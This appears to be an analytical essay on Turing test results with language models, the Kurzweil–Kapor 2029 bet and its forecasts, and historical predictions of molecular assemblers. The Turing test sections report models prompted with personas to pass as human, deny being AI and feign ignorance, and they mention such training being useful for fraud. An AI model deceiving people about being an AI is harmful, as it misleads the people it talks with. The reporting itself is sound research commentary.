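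Other formats give mixed results. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* describes a small experiment in which 17 people and 19 language models talked in groups and all judged one another. Participants sometimes mistook models for people, but human traits were recognisable. Speech seems considerably harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that converse aloud, human listeners classified 84% of the human–machine dialogues correctly. This shows that passing in text doesn't guarantee passing in speech, though it isn't a Turing test in the text-only sense.

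### What the judges asked and what misled them

Most judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games made small talk. They asked about daily life or personal details in 61% of games and touched on opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and asked questions meant to test knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

Questions about the weather and about human experience were among the least effective at exposing a model. A language model has no body, but it is trained on human writing, which includes a great deal about how it feels to be in love or to stand in the wind.

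When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's style of writing (27%), such as a typo or a casual phrase, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many cited only a feeling. Verdicts were more accurate when judges noticed how directly a witness handled questions, or noticed that a witness didn't know something any AI should know. GPT-4.5 therefore had to appear not to know the answers to questions it could easily have answered.

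The Finnish experiment shows most clearly how a cue can mislead judges. Participants cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 assessments, of which only 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In one example, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One told the child, in very casual Finnish, to worry less about other people's opinions. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge took the casual answer to be the human's because of a missing comma and a slangy verb.

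Segersven and Henttonen point out that in games between people, language had been the most reliable way to catch an impostor. Judges relied on it again with a machine that is unusually good at language. They did better when they probed the known limits of language models, giving more correct answers than wrong ones, but they did this in only 24 of 178 assessments. The judges' errors look correctable, since someone who knew that slang is easy for a model would have avoided many of them.

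### Objections to calling it a pass

Turing wanted amateur judges, so the complaint that these judges were amateurs only limits what we can infer about a determined investigator. The undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific workers against every machine, and the UC San Diego paper suggests this was because they could question one another about campus life. But their advantage was small against GPT-4.5 with the persona, which fooled them 69% of the time and the Prolific workers 76%. Nobody has yet shown how much training the judges would help, but it might help a lot, since so many of their mistakes came from bad assumptions about AI.

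The human witnesses may also have contributed to the result. BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* notes that the outcome depends on how the other person responds. A participant taking part for course credit or a small payment may type a few dull replies and lose to a livelier machine. But witnesses from the same pool beat ELIZA and GPT-4o more than three times out of four, so they can't have been that unconvincing. More motivated witnesses would probably have lowered the 73%, but I doubt they would have lowered it to GPT-4o's level.

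None of these experiments properly tested a long continuous conversation, in which a machine has to remember what it has claimed about its life and keep the story consistent under questioning. The 15-minute replication rebuts the claim that the machines escaped detection only because judges ran out of time after a few messages, but it is weak evidence of how a machine would do in the two-hour interviews in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. The Finnish games seem closer, since they lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but participants were judging and answering at the same time, and the median judge asked only five questions.

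A more interesting objection is that the result depended on a persona. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with a human-written persona and 36% without one. Ben Bergen, one of the experimenters, said the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. On this view, part of the credit belongs to the people who thought of having the model play a shy young person who uses slang.

Some instruction is unavoidable, because commercial chatbots normally say they are AI when asked. The human witnesses also had instructions. Turing's forecast was about what people would be able to *program* a computer to do, so it seems odd to disqualify a machine because a person told it how to behave. The prompt is part of the system if the question is whether somebody can build a system that passes.

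The Finnish experiment is better evidence of what the model can do without such help. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. The suggested prompt described a character aged 18 to 35 who writes quickly on a phone, forgets details, hesitates, and sometimes dodges a question. It also included warnings against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement, which are habits of chatbots. The researchers added only the instruction about length. So a 2026 model could apparently produce much of the guidance that Jones and Bergen had to write for GPT-4.5, although a person still had to request it. One experiment with 36 games can't show that a self-written prompt works as well as a human-written one.

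### Intelligence or resemblance to people?

Turing expected the game to test intelligence because a judge could ask about almost anything. In practice the judges mostly chatted, and the scores had little to do with ability. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which mainly turns the user's own words into questions, even though GPT-4o can write programs and explain physics. A page of instructions about what character to play roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making it any better at reasoning. Across 37 AI systems, Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the ability to imitate humans and the usual measures of AI performance.

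This evidence fits Jones and Bergen's view of the test as a measure of humanlikeness better than it fits Turing's expectation. A machine that answers every question perfectly will lose, and the persona helped partly by making the model seem less capable. Some AGI-09 respondents thought that hiding superior abilities would be the hardest part of the test. A machine does have to hide them, but this was easier than those respondents expected, because a written description of a character was enough.

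Passing the test still requires some ability. ELIZA never came near 50%, and sustaining an unscripted conversation on topics the judge chooses takes a lot of knowledge about language and ordinary life. Segersven and Henttonen argue that people who dismiss this as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation needs. They prefer to use the test to measure whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, and they expect the answer to vary between communities. In an earlier Turing test that Segersven and a colleague ran among rock climbers, the language model used the right slang and got the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

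## When do forecasters expect a longer, expert-judged test to be passed?

In late 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected a machine to pass a long adversarial Turing test in about 2029. The best-known test of this kind will settle a $20,000 bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, which Kurzweil wins if a machine passes before the end of 2029. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of this at 85%, while traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put it at 60%. The two groups probably disagree less about what language models can do than about whether anyone will prepare a machine for the test and how the organisers will run it.

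### A date from 1999

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) each explained why he expected to win. Their bet was the first administered by the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit devoted to long-term thinking. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Kurzweil (2014), in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, recalled that he predicted a pass in the first half of the 21st century in a 1989 book, and narrowed this to 2029 in a 1999 book, three years before the bet. He said that AI experts at a Stanford conference soon afterwards expected it to take hundreds of years, if it happened at all. He also recalled a consensus of 25 to 50 years at the AI@50 meeting in 2006, but this seems inconsistent with the poll in which 82% of respondents there answered "more than 50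 years" or "never". He may have been thinking of a different question, but he seems to have overstated how quickly experts came to agree with him.

He still expects human-level AI around 2029, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, published by the Hungarian news site itmania.hu in September 2026. La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reports that he thinks the prediction may even prove conservative.

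People wrote to congratulate Kurzweil when the Reading organisers announced in 2014 that Eugene Goostman had passed, but he did not claim victory. He objected that a five-minute test is short enough for a chatbot to fool naive judges, and that posing as a 13-year-old foreigner restricts the conversation. He then questioned the chatbot himself. It claimed to have forgotten how many marbles are in a bowl when you add two to two, and it kept asking where he lived after he had told it. In 2005 he had predicted that there would be premature claims, and that a machine would be able to pass long before most people agreed that one had. If he is right, he could lose the bet because its deadline is fixed.

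### How a machine passes

Kurzweil wrote the rules in consultation with Kapor, and they spent months negotiating them. The procedure has five steps:

1. A committee of three people organises the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses someone with a middle-ground position.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human foils, who compete with the machine and try to come across as human. The judges should not know the foils personally or by reputation.
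3. Each judge interviews the machine and the three foils by text, for two hours each. This takes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in total.
4. Each judge says whether each of the four candidates is a human or a machine, and ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).
5. The machine passes if it meets two conditions. At least two judges must have called it human, and its median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

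Two hours is 24 times as long as the standard five-minute test. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, it would allow about 175 messages. Only the machine has to lie about its life, though all the candidates may. Kurzweil considered this a real handicap, because most people can't invent a life story and keep it consistent under questioning.

The rules leave the choice of judges to the committee's "best judgment" and don't require experts. Kapor describes "a smart judge bent on exposing" the machine, and Kurzweil assumes a competent one. Three clever journalists could fit both descriptions, as could three people who test language models for a living, but the second group would probably be much harder to fool. The rules also exclude anyone who enhances their own intelligence with machine intelligence, including through an external computer, so a judge presumably couldn't ask another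 AI for help.

### An invented trial

Suppose the three judges return these verdicts and ranks:

| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | human, 3 | human, 2 | machine, 1 | 2 |
| Foil 1 | human, 4 | human, 3 | human, 4 | 4 |
| Foil 2 | human, 2 | human, 4 | human, 3 | 3 |
| Foil 3 | machine, 1 | machine, 1 | human, 2 | 1 |

The computer meets the first condition because two of the three judges, A and B, called it human. It fails the second because its median rank of 2 matches or beats that of only one foil, so Kapor would win this trial.

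With only three judges, one close call can decide the result. If judge B had found the computer slightly more human than Foil 1 and swapped their ranks, the computer's ranks would be 3, 3 and 1, with a median of 3. This would equal Foil 2's median and beat Foil 3's, so the computer would pass.

Chance therefore matters a lot, even for a machine that the judges can't tell from the foils at all. If each judge ranks the candidates at random and calls the lowest one a machine, the machine has a median rank of 3 or 4 half the time, and then it always passes. With a median of 2, it passes only if at least two foils also have medians of 2 or lower. This adds 1 in 16 to its chance of passing, for a total of 9 in 16, or about 56%.

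The rules require at least three such trials per session but don't specify how many the machine has to pass. If the trials are independent, a perfect imitator would pass all three about 18% of the time, at least two about 59% of the time, and at least one about 92% of the time. The committee will presumably have to decide this, and its choice could matter more than another year of progress in AI. If judges found a machine more human than real people, it would pass more often. For example, if each judge placed it in the top two with 73% probability (GPT-4.5's win rate in five-minute games), it would pass at least 82% of individual trials.

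### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil treated the hardware and software of intelligence as separate problems. For the hardware, he estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second at each connection. The result is 2 × 10^16 operations per second, which he expected conventional silicon chips to reach before 2020. He thought computing would keep growing past the physical limits of any one technology, because researchers had replaced earlier technologies as they reached their limits, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

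In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil reported that a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. That is a doubling roughly every 17 months.

He considered the software harder, and expected it to come from studying the brain. In 2002 scientists had detailed models of several dozen of the several hundred types of neuron, and he said they had worked out how about two dozen of the several hundred brain regions operate. Brain scanning was improving exponentially too. He expected that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections from close up. He thought researchers could learn the principles of each region even without these scanners or a map of every connection.

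Kurzweil argued that people could understand something as complicated as a brain because its initial design has to fit in the genome, which he estimated holds only 23 million bytes of useful information. The brain's 100 trillion connections come mostly from random growth and learning, so engineers would need to copy only the learning machinery. The machine could then educate itself by reading literature and millions of web pages, much faster than a person could.

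The development of language models best matches that last step, which takes up very little of his essay. They learned to converse from enormous amounts of text, using enormous amounts of computing power. The brain research turned out to be unnecessary. Nobody sent scanners through the capillaries, and the developers of GPT-4.5 didn't build it as a copy of brain regions. If a machine passes by 2029, Kurzweil's trend in computing will partly explain why he got the date right, but his account of the software will have been mostly wrong.

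The results also cast doubt on Kurzweil's claim that no "set of tricks or simpler algorithms" could pass a properly designed test without fully human-level intelligence. A persona prompt is arguably such a trick, and it was enough for a model to be judged human more often than real people in five-minute tests. He can reply that a five-minute test isn't properly designed, as he said in 2014. But then detecting intelligence would depend entirely on the extra time and the choice of judges, and nobody has shown that these are enough.

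### Kapor's argument

Kapor argued that people talk the way they do because they have bodies, depend on their surroundings, have feelings that shape what they can think, and are aware of themselves. He thought computers lacked these traits, so he expected a good judge to expose one by asking about the experiences that come from having them.

Kapor's most specific argument was about tacit knowledge, the things people know but have never put into words. He thought that people learn mainly from experience, with book learning added on top, and that most of what they know about physical and emotional life is tacit. If so, a machine couldn't learn it even by reading every book. Kapor allowed that a computer might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but he expected judges to catch it through what it couldn't know.

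He also gave two reasons to distrust optimists. In the 1980s, companies had promised that "expert systems", programs built from specialists' rules, would match human experts in many fields, and the resulting investment boom collapsed. Scientists had also often compared the body to the latest machine, for example the brain to a telephone switchboard, and later abandoned the comparison. He expected them to abandon the comparison of brains to computers too.

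Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called Kapor's essay a thorough and concise statement of the classic arguments. He agreed with Kapor that responding appropriately to emotion is the most complex thing people do and the heart of the test, but he thought engineers could reproduce this ability because it is something the brain does. He also expected a simulated body to be good enough for a machine that lacks a real one.

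The short tests count against the argument from tacit knowledge. If knowledge of bodily and emotional life were missing from written text, questions about it should have been the best way to catch a language model, but in Jones and Bergen's games questions about human experience were among the least effective. Kapor has also been wrong so far in expecting missing knowledge to give machines away, because the models mostly had to avoid appearing too knowledgeable.

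The evidence has weakened Kapor's claim that text can't teach a machine to talk about human experience, but it has done little to weaken his claim that a determined judge would find the gaps. Segersven's rock climbers found a model unconvincing on fear and the discipline of training, which is the kind of failure Kapor predicted. Kapor's judge would also have two hours to pursue one line of questioning, such as asking how an injury happened and then returning to it an hour later. No published experiment has tried that with a recent model.

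### Forecasts of a long test

Barnett's question about the bet stood at 85% on 30 October 2025, with 525 forecasters. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which has no deadline, had 175. The 60% comes from Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which resolves only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner. In a larger Manifold market, *AGI When?*, traders predict the year in which an AI capable of passing a high-quality adversarial test will exist.

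| Forecast | Date of reading | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a machine passes the bet's test before 2030 | 19 September 2025 | 85% |
| | 30 October 2025 | 85% |
| Metaculus, long adversarial test, median | 22 February 2025 | December 2028 |
| | 19 September 2025 | April 2029 |
| | 17 October 2025 | May 2029 |
| Manifold, Long Now declares Kurzweil the winner | 13 July 2025 | 60% |
| Manifold, high-quality test, average year | 8 April 2025 | 2031 |
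| | 14 December 2025 | 2032 |
| | 9 May 2026 | 2046 |

Between February and October 2025, the median date forecast on Metaculus slipped about five months later. Jones and Bergen reported GPT-4.5's win during the same period, so forecasters evidently didn't treat a five-minute pass as a reason to expect a long one sooner. Forecasters were also very uncertain. In October, they gave a 25% chance that no machine would pass before October 2033. These readings are about a year old, so they can't reflect what models released in 2026 can do.

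The Manifold average is a mean, so a small chance of a very late date pulls it up. One trader noticed that the headline year was 2031 while the market gave a 62% chance to 2029 or earlier, which puts the median no later than 2029. The last option also covers every year from 2049 onwards.

Even so, the jump from 2032 to 2046 is far too large for the averaging method to explain. With 2049 as the latest possible value, an average of 2046 implies less than a 20% chance of 2029 or earlier. Traders are unlikely to have become that pessimistic about AI within five months. They may instead have changed their views on how Manifold will settle the market, or a few large bets may have moved the price. The 2046 figure is therefore poor evidence of when a machine will be *able* to pass.

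### Why Manifold gives Kurzweil a lower chance

The gap between 85% and 60% may partly reflect the different dates and people. Manifold's traders also mention practical obstacles. For Kurzweil to win, a machine has to be capable of passing, someone has to prepare and enter it, and it has to succeed on the day in front of a committee that has agreed on the details. A forecaster who is 85% sure of each of these three steps, given the ones before it, should give Kurzweil only a 61% chance of winning. To reach 85% overall, the forecaster would need to be about 95% sure of each step. That looks too confident for a test that a perfect imitator could fail by bad luck, so a forecast nearer Manifold's 60% seems more reasonable.

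Maintaining a false identity through two hours of hostile questions would probably take special training. Companies have little reason to sell a model that convincingly denies being an AI, so somebody would have to pay for a machine with almost no use outside the test, except perhaps fraud. One trader on Manifold thought that nobody would ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, and that Kurzweil should therefore lose on the letter of the rules. This is too strong, because a prompt was enough to make models pose as human in the short tests, Kurzweil can choose the machine himself, and other people can retrain LLaMa-3.1-405B, whose weights Meta has published.

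According to *The Singularity is Nearer*, Wink's reader's notes on Kurzweil's 2024 book, AI now has to "play dumb" to pass as a person because it is too fast and too well informed. A model can easily keep up a slow, ignorant persona for eight messages, but over two hours a judge can check whether the ignorance is consistent, for instance by asking a supposed nurse about drug doses and then about medieval law.

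Some traders thought it would break the spirit of the bet if Kapor won because the machine was too clever. Others replied that Kapor wrote about exact imitation from the start, and the rules support them, since the judges decide who is human, not who is intelligent. Kurzweil's one possible recourse is a rule change. He and Kapor are allowed to change a rule that conflicts with Turing's intent of detecting human-level intelligence, and Kurzweil could argue that failing a machine for excessive ability conflicts with it. But Kapor would have to agree, and he has no obvious reason to.

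The test also has to take place. The Long Now Foundation expects to hold a final session in 2029, but anyone who wants an earlier session normally has to raise the money for it, and the foundation may refuse to hold more than two. A trader who asked when the tests would happen learned that none seemed to be planned. Kurzweil may therefore get only one or two attempts, and a machine that first becomes good enough in December 2029 would probably be too late to be tested.

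A forecast about a contest can become impossible to score if the contest stops being held. In *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, Metaculus asked forecasters when a program would win the contest's medal for passing a Turing test. The median answer was 2031, but the contests had stopped, and the question was resolved as "Ambiguous".

Kurzweil or Kapor could also concede. One trader on Manifold considered this the best chance of settling the markets on such tests. Another suggested that Kapor might concede if he became convinced that AI was capable enough, even if no machine had been trained to pass the test. Because Kurzweil could win this way without a machine passing, his odds on Manifold are not purely a forecast about the test.

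### The test as one part of a larger forecast

Metaculus also includes a Turing test in its questions about general AI. Its "weakly general AI" question has four criteria, one of which is reliably passing a test equivalent to the one for the Loebner silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four, because it is the only one with opponents trying to make the machine fail. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median forecast of August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters.

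The stricter question about the first general AI requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial test in which people can send images and audio files as well as text. According to the wording quoted by Longterm Wiki, judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that favour the humans, and a single well-designed demonstration is enough. The same system must also have general robotic abilities. In July 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 forecasters was October 2032.

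These dates limit how late the forecasts for the Turing tests inside the questions should be. A system can't meet every criterion before it meets one of them, so forecasters who give October 2032 for the whole list should have a median no later than that for the two-hour test. By the same reasoning, the median for the silver-medal test should be no later than August 2028. Both limits are compatible with the May 2029 median for a long test, although the tests and the forecasters differ.

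### Ng's replacement test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed testing computers on work tasks instead of on how well they imitate people. In what he calls the Turing-AGI Test, either a computer or a skilled professional would be given a machine with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge would design several days of work for the subject, who might, for example, train as a call-centre operator and then take calls and receive feedback. The computer passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

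Ng complained that companies lower the bar for AGI to describe it as imminent, which misleads students choosing what to study and executives choosing what to fund. He thought the original Turing test rewards the wrong skill, since programs in the Loebner contests had to fake typing errors to fool judges, but he wanted to keep the judge's freedom to ask for anything. Developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to benchmarks with published questions, but they can't prepare the same way for a task the judge hasn't revealed.

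Ng's test would be easier for a machine than Kurzweil's bet in two ways, because the machine wouldn't have to lie about its life or hide what it knows. But it would be harder to score. Instead of just deciding who is human, judges would have to decide what counts as skilled work, which could depend heavily on the job. Ng gave no date for a pass and wrote that it would be a good thing if every system failed, since that would deflate the hype.

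The closest forecast is for a business task. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 13% chance that before 2030 an AI would turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months when instructed to, according to the related questions listed beside Barnett's. They gave the Kurzweil–Kapor test 85%. Most skilled people couldn't complete the business task, so 13% is probably too low for Ng's test, which only requires the machine to match a competent professional.

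## When did experts expect a molecular assembler?

Forecasters writing between 1985 and 2013 expected a molecular assembler sometime between 2000 and about 2040, usually ten to twenty years after they were writing. Drexler made several of these forecasts and warned more than once that his dates were guesses. He also broke one forecast down into steps, which shows what he was assuming. Most of the other forecasters gave little beyond a date.

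### Thirty years, or "several decades"?

According to Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), Drexler predicted in 1986 that assemblers would exist in 30 years, which would mean 2016. MIT Technology Review summarised his prediction more loosely as "a few decades".

The looser summary is closer to what Drexler wrote in the chapter on long life in *Engines of Creation*. The timeline in that chapter is for cell repair machines, devices small enough to enter a cell and fix its damaged molecules. He expected nanotechnology to bring early versions "within several decades" and thought advanced versions might follow quickly. He added that "dates must remain mere guesses", though he considered a guess better than none.

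He then imagined a thirty-year-old reader, who would be only sixty after another thirty years of great advances in biotechnology. According to life tables, a thirty-year-old could expect to live almost fifty more years. He thought better medicine would probably extend the reader's life into the 2040s or 2050s, when rejuvenation might be possible. This example may be one source of the thirty-year figure, although its thirty years are for progress in biotechnology.

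Building the repair machines would require assemblers, or something like them, so assemblers would have to come first. "About thirty years" is therefore a fair paraphrase of the forecast for assemblers, but it sounds more precise than the passage. The chapter's argument would also hold with a much later date, because it only requires rejuvenation to arrive while today's thirty-year-olds are alive.

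A year earlier, in a talk to a life-extension meeting in May 1985, *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, Drexler (1985) estimated when two steps towards an assembler would come, but didn't say when assemblers themselves would arrive. He said that computer-aided design and robotics would start to shorten engineering projects drastically in about 20 years, plus or minus 10. He also paraphrased a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, who thought it might take 10 or 15 years, or perhaps less, to learn to design proteins from scratch. Drexler said engineers would then build machines out of protein, use them to put reactive molecules in chosen places, and so make better machines from harder materials, ending with assemblers.

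Protein design, the first step, came early. By Drexler's account, Bill DeGrado of the chemical company DuPont designed a protein from scratch in 1988, three years after the talk. But the scientists who followed him mostly wanted to understand natural proteins, and Drexler complained that they put little or no effort into making parts for larger machines. The early success therefore did little to bring the later steps closer.

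### Fifteen years, step by step

In 1991 Drexler and two co-authors published *Unbounding the Future*, a popular book about nanotechnology. One of its chapters, Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, answers the question of when nanotechnology will arrive with "No one knows." Drexler and his co-authors explained that engineers can calculate how a molecular machine will behave, but nobody can calculate how long people will take to develop one.

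A year later an interviewer pressed Drexler for a time frame, and he worked one out aloud. The interview, by Eisenhart (1992), in *Nanotechnology*, contains the most detailed of his dated forecasts. By then he favoured a route that started from the atomic force microscope, a scanning probe microscope that feels a surface with a fine tip. The steps were:

1. Attach a protein, such as a fragment of an antibody, to the tip so that it can grip other molecules. Several laboratory researchers had told Drexler that a crude prototype looked like a few months of work.
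2. Turn the prototype into a capable instrument and learn to build with it. This might take five years, and the instrument could then make machines with about a hundred moving parts.
3. Use those machines to make a device about 100 nanometres across that does molecular construction itself, following instructions broadcast as sound. A further "multi-year" effort would lead to products in visible quantities.
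4. Add another layer of advances to reach advanced molecular manufacturing, which could make a very wide range of materials and structures. With large resources, this might take another five years.

Drexler said the sequence added up to fifteen years, which would mean 2007. The second and fourth steps account for ten of those years, so he was apparently allowing about five for the third. He immediately added that he wouldn't place any great confidence in the total.

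He expected rapid progress because the experiments would be quick and cheap. A researcher could try an operation, probe the result to see what went wrong, and try again the next day, using equipment that cost about as much as a high-end workstation. Building the first instruments would take a few years and a few million dollars, and venture capitalists could supply the money. Each stage would also produce something to sell. For example, a molecular device that read DNA would be valuable even if only one existed, because the information it produced would be worth far more than the device.

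Bayesian Investor argues that the 1986 forecast assumed a government able to run something like the Manhattan Project. That may be true of the 1986 forecast, but the 1992 plan starts with a handful of people and mostly funds itself, with large sums arriving only near the end.

The plan's main weakness is that Drexler added up durations he called "plausible", which gives a total closer to an optimistic case than to a median. If each of the three five-year stages had an even chance of finishing on time and otherwise took ten years, the whole programme would have a one-in-eight chance of finishing within fifteen years and would take 22.5 years on average. This would move the expected date from 2007 to about 2015, even if every part of the plan proved possible.

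The later steps are also vaguer. Drexler could describe the first instrument in some detail and had spoken to people who thought they could build it. But he and his collaborator Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, had designed bearings and gears that he admitted nobody could make with anything like the tools of 1992. Most of the progress toward tools that could make them had to come in the last five years of the forecast.

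### 2015 and the shrinking transistor

Another way to estimate a date was to extrapolate from computer chips. Their transistors had been shrinking exponentially, and Patrick Arnett, an IBM researcher, said in the 1991 book that the curve would reach the atomic scale "at 2020 or so".

Drexler and his co-authors didn't think this curve led to an assembler. Chip makers lay down and remove atoms in bulk, without controlling where each one goes, so Drexler and his co-authors thought chip-making methods could play at most a supporting role. They compared the idea to making wristwatches with bulldozers. By their argument, Arnett's date is when chip makers will run out of room for further shrinking, and a different technology would have to take over from there.

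Two years later, however, Drexler used the same kind of trend to predict when his own technology would arrive. In a 1993 piece for *Wired*, preserved in Elon University's database of predictions, he wrote that trends in miniaturization pointed to "remarkable results around 2015". By then, he wrote, devices would be the size of molecules, a million 1993 supercomputers would fit in a pocket, and manufacturers would use molecules as building blocks.

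The 2015 date has a weaker basis than the 2007 date, although it is later and sounds more cautious, because the trend in transistor sizes doesn't show how hard it is to build with single molecules. The date could be defended on the grounds that the computer industry would want a new method, and pay for it, once the old one reached its limits, but demand doesn't guarantee that a replacement will be ready. Kurzweil used a similar argument to predict that computing would keep growing after silicon.

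In 1994 Drexler said it was conservative to plan on 20 years if you were counting on the benefits of nanotechnology, and on 10 if you were worried that a competitor would get there first. James Lewis, writing in 2018 for the Foresight Institute, which was founded in 1986 to promote Drexler's vision, considered this about the clearest statement on timing in the institute's first decade.

These are planning assumptions, and being "conservative" here means assuming that good things will come late and dangerous things early. Judging by the two numbers together, Drexler seems to have expected assemblers to arrive between 2004 and 2014, with some chance of a date outside that range. Twenty years was meant as a safe estimate at the late end of the range, so someone who remembers only that figure could mistake it for his best guess.

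### Five dates in *Wired*

In 1995 *Wired* asked five researchers to name the year in which a molecular assembler would exist:

| Panelist | Field | Molecular assembler |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Smalley | chemistry | 2000 |
| Robert Birge | chemistry | 2005 |
| J. Storrs Hall | computer science | 2010 |
| K. Eric Drexler | molecular nanotechnology | 2015 |
| Donald Brenner | materials science | 2025 |
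| **Mean** | | **2011** |

The median is 2010, so the choice of average makes little difference here. If Brenner had answered 2100, though, the mean would have risen to 2026 with no change in the median. Neither average represents a consensus, since the answers ranged from five to thirty years away.

Drexler gave the second-latest date, a year later than the one he had called conservative in 1994. He may have become slightly less optimistic or have been repeating the date from his 1993 contribution.

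Smalley's answer, the earliest date of all, looks stranger because he later became the best-known critic of assemblers. He won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for his part in discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule.

A likely explanation is that Smalley was picturing a more modest machine. In a 1997 newspaper interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, Pescovitz asked him what stood in the way of a universal assembler. Smalley said that a robot's fingers would be too fat to place single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. A chemical reaction depends on how 10 or 20 nearby atoms move, each in three directions, so the machine would have to control about 60 movements at once. But he thought a finger with a catalyst or an enzyme at the end could do it.

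A chemist has reason to think such a device is close. Enzymes already control all those movements, and in every living cell a molecular machine called the ribosome builds proteins from genetic instructions. Chemists have also been making molecules for generations. If an assembler is an enzyme that people can steer, building one means adding a single ability to things that already work. The next earliest date, 2005, also came from a chemist, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

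Drexler had a much larger machine in mind. In 1985 he had described assemblers that could build almost any arrangement of atoms that a chemist would consider reasonably bonded, including copies of themselves. In his account, they would come at the end of a long series of machines that built better machines. Smalley doubted that a universal assembler would fit into a cubic micron, the size enthusiasts assumed. At a cubic centimetre, it would be a trillion times larger, and billions of them would no longer fit in a coffee cup.

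The number of machines determines how fast they could build an object. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so a single tool placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build a one-gram object. Somebody could have expected the first tool by 2000 and still thought a factory full of them was centuries away. Smalley's 2000 and Drexler's 2015 may therefore be dates for different machines, and the years alone don't show which kind Birge, Brenner and Hall had in mind.

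Smalley may also have changed his mind. By 1997, three years before his predicted date, he said there was "no sensible way of telling" how long it would take, and that the field seemed very far from great examples. He added that it would seem that way until the morning the news appeared in the paper.

### Forecasts after 2000

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a technical survey by Merkle and the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas, gave a range of dates, whereas earlier forecasts had given a single date. Freitas and Merkle considered a molecular assembler plausible within one to two decades, or 2014 to 2024. They reported that most estimates ran from one to four decades, and that a minority of knowledgeable observers expected it to take longer.

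Freitas and Merkle also explained why nobody could yet give a much better estimate. Engineers can't build an assembler without a design, and in 2004 they didn't have a complete one. Merkle compared the work to planning a mountain climb by choosing the highest camp first, then the camp below it, and so on down to a place the climbers can already reach. Drexler called this method "backward chaining". The stages in between depend on the final design, so until someone finishes it, nobody knows how many there are or how long each will take. Their estimate of one to two decades was therefore an informed judgement rather than a sum of known steps. They argued that publishing workable designs could shorten the wait considerably.

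In 2005, Lewis recounts, Kurzweil named 2025 as the most likely year for the debut of advanced nanotechnology, with medical nanorobots among its earliest uses. He expected manufacturing based on nanotechnology to be widespread by the late 2020s, when a product would cost about as much as downloading its design. The 2025 date fits the forecast in his Turing test bet essay of tiny brain scanners by 2022 to 2027. Like that forecast, it presumably relied on exponential trends continuing. His dates also left very little time between the first working systems and an industry large enough to change the economy.

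By 2006 Drexler had stopped naming years, at least in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the new edition of his first book. In its opening letter, he wrote only that such abilities "may arrive sooner than most would expect" (Drexler, 2006). Further study had also persuaded him that tiny self-replicating assemblers were needlessly complex and inefficient. He now described nanofactories instead, in which a 10-kilogram system would make 10 kilograms of products within hours. He had already analysed desktop-scale systems of this kind in his 1992 textbook *Nanosystems*, so the person who had made the term "assembler" famous was already working on a different design when *Wired* asked about assemblers in 1995.

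The most serious attempt to lay out a path was the *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems*, which the Foresight Institute published in 2007 with the research organisation Battelle and the Waitt Family Foundation. "Productive nanosystems" are nanoscale systems that make things. The experts who welcomed the roadmap treated it as a guide to research. Foresight's *Nanotechnology experts comment on Roadmap for atomically precise manufacturing* collects seven of their reactions, none of which includes a date. Jim Von Ehr, who ran the nanotechnology company Zyvex Labs, praised it for bringing many disciplines together into research pathways, and the head of a Singaporean institute called it the first attempt to identify the challenges.

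Thomas Theis of IBM compared it with the semiconductor industry's roadmap, which covers the continuing effort to shrink the transistor. Dates were harder to set here because nobody had built even a crude productive nanosystem of the advanced kind. Chip makers could measure last year's transistors and set a target for next year's, but here there was no rate of improvement to extend. Eleven years later, Lewis suggested that it might be time for another look at "paths, progress, and possible timelines".

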